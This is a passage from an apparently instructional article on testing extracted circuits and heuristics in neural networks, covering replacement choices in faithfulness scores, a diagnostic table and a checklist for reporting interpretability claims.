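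Geng and colleagues also found larger failures when they made more pairs by swapping components of published circuits for others. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the four tasks had a loss of at least 5 points. On the year task, zero replacement misranked 53.4% of pairs, compared with 4.4% under resampling, and the average loss was 25.5 points. In one artificial network with a known mechanism, zero replacement often scored altered circuits above the true one, and those circuits did 61 points worse on average.

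Agreement among several scores from the same runs isn't independent confirmation. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by two other measures, based on the gap between right and wrong answers. In 1,354 comparisons of the circuits found by the search methods on the language-model tasks, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. All three were computed using the same replacements, so the same flaw could have affected them all.

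To test whether the replacements cause the wrong preferences, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on a second set of prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and restored some of the full model's signals outside them. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the preference on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough for 60 pairs.

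The result shows that the surroundings can decide which circuit scores better, even when the circuits do not change. The figure of 96 is less impressive given that the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair. If each attempt had a 6% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. A useful control would be to restore the same number of signals for pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, and count how often the ranking becomes wrong. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

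### A diagnostic guide

Many disagreements have simple causes. The two tests may have used different inputs, one may have counted datasets while the other took an average, or the difference may be smaller than the sampling error. Recomputing both scores on the same fresh inputs rules these out. The table lists what to consider if the disagreement remains.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next test |
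|---|---|---|
| High agreement, low IIA | The network reaches the same answers by other steps | Score rival heuristics at the same place |
| | The alignment points to the wrong place | Search other layers and directions, then score on fresh pairs |
| | Swaps create states that never occur normally | Inspect the failed swaps, and try sources that resemble the base |
| High IIA, failure on shifted inputs | Two variables coincide on familiar inputs | Swap values between inputs on which they differ |
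| | The network works differently on the new inputs | Repeat the alignment search there, with rival heuristics |
| | The search overfitted its inputs | Score the same alignment on fresh familiar inputs |
| High loss recovered, poor match on single inputs | Errors on different inputs cancel | Compare outputs with the network's own, input by input |
| | The heuristic groups inputs correctly but gives wrong answers | Measure plain agreement |
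| | The baseline is too easy to beat | Add a constant guess and recompute |
| Good text score, no causal effect | Other units carry the same information | Replace those units together |
| | Later layers ignore the unit | Set the unit to extreme values and watch the output |
| | The text fits only the strongest activations | Test passages that fit the text but may not activate the unit |

When agreement is high and IIA is low, the easiest thing to try is another heuristic, as replacing Rule C with Rule D shows. The failed swaps help distinguish the other possible causes. If the network's output after a failed swap lies just on the wrong side of the threshold, as in Geiger and colleagues' toy network, the heuristic may be nearly right and the activations slightly imprecise. If it lies far on the wrong side, the swapped part probably stores something else. When no heuristic does well anywhere,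 the claim should be limited to what passed the tests. For Rule C, that claim is that the network outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

A heuristic's IIA can fall on shifted inputs even when its agreement with the network holds. Suppose again that a equals b in all the available data, and someone claims that h stores a AND c, which the network then combines with b. On the four familiar inputs, all 16 swaps come out as predicted. The heuristic also gives the right output on all eight inputs, because it computes the same function as Rule D. But across all eight inputs, only 52 of the 64 swaps come out as predicted, because a AND c can now differ from b AND c. Agreement on the shifted inputs is therefore the first thing to measure. If it falls, the heuristic is wrong about behaviour there, and the alignment is secondary. If agreement holds but IIA falls, either the alignment no longer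 fits or the heuristic's steps were wrong from the start.

When loss recovered is high, the first check is plain agreement, for the reasons given in the section on causal scrubbing. If agreement is also high, the next step is to list the inputs whose loss changed most under scrubbing and look for what they have in common. Random test inputs may miss the worst cases. Geng and colleagues mention earlier work that searched for inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model, and the same search would work for a scrubbed network.

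A unit with a good description but no effect on the output may still be useful, because other units may have the same function, as the knockouts in the arithmetic study suggest. An experimenter should therefore look for other units that respond to the same inputs and replace them as a group, using an equally large group of unrelated units as a control. If replacing the group has no effect either, the description may still be true of the activations, but it does not belong in an explanation of the output. The prompts should also contain what the unit detects, since a unit that detects negation cannot change the answer on prompts without negation.

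Two heuristics may also swap ranks when the experimenter repeats a test with zero replacement instead of resampling. Neither ranking should count as evidence until the experimenter knows which missing signals cause the swap. Restoring the missing signals a few at a time can identify the ones responsible, which may belong in the heuristic.

### What a report must state

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can refute and reproduce. For an extracted heuristic, a reader can do neither without the following information:

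- **The claim.** The heuristic in full, the inputs it covers, the output it predicts, and whether it is meant to describe behaviour only or the network's steps as well. A claim about steps needs its alignment.
- **The inputs.** Where they came from, how many there were, which ones the extraction and any tuning used, and how often the network gives each answer and makes mistakes.
- **The search.** Every heuristic, layer, alignment and description that the experimenter tried, including those that failed.
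- **The behavioural scores.** Agreement and kappa together, agreement on the network's errors, and results for each kind of shifted input.
- **The interventions.** Which parts the experimenter replaced and with what values, how many replacements should have changed the output, and the score under at least one other kind of replacement.
- **The losses.** For loss recovered, the original, scrubbed and baseline losses themselves, along with the loss of a constant guess.
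- **The simulator.** For text, the model or people who made the predictions, how the test passages were chosen, and how much the score changed when the whole procedure was repeated.
- **The controls.** Scores for a simple rule that uses nothing from the network, for a heuristic extracted from a different network, and for the same search on a network with random weights.
- **The pass marks.** When the experimenter set them, whether they apply to averages or to individual datasets, and a description of the cases that failed.

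The central part of such a report on Rule C could be brief: "Rule C matches the network on all eight possible inputs. We also claimed that h stores a AND b. Across all 64 possible swaps of h, kappa was 1/7, and the rule correctly predicted the output for 6 of the 12 swaps that changed it. We withdraw the claim about h. Rule D, which we tried afterwards, correctly predicted the output for all 64 swaps."
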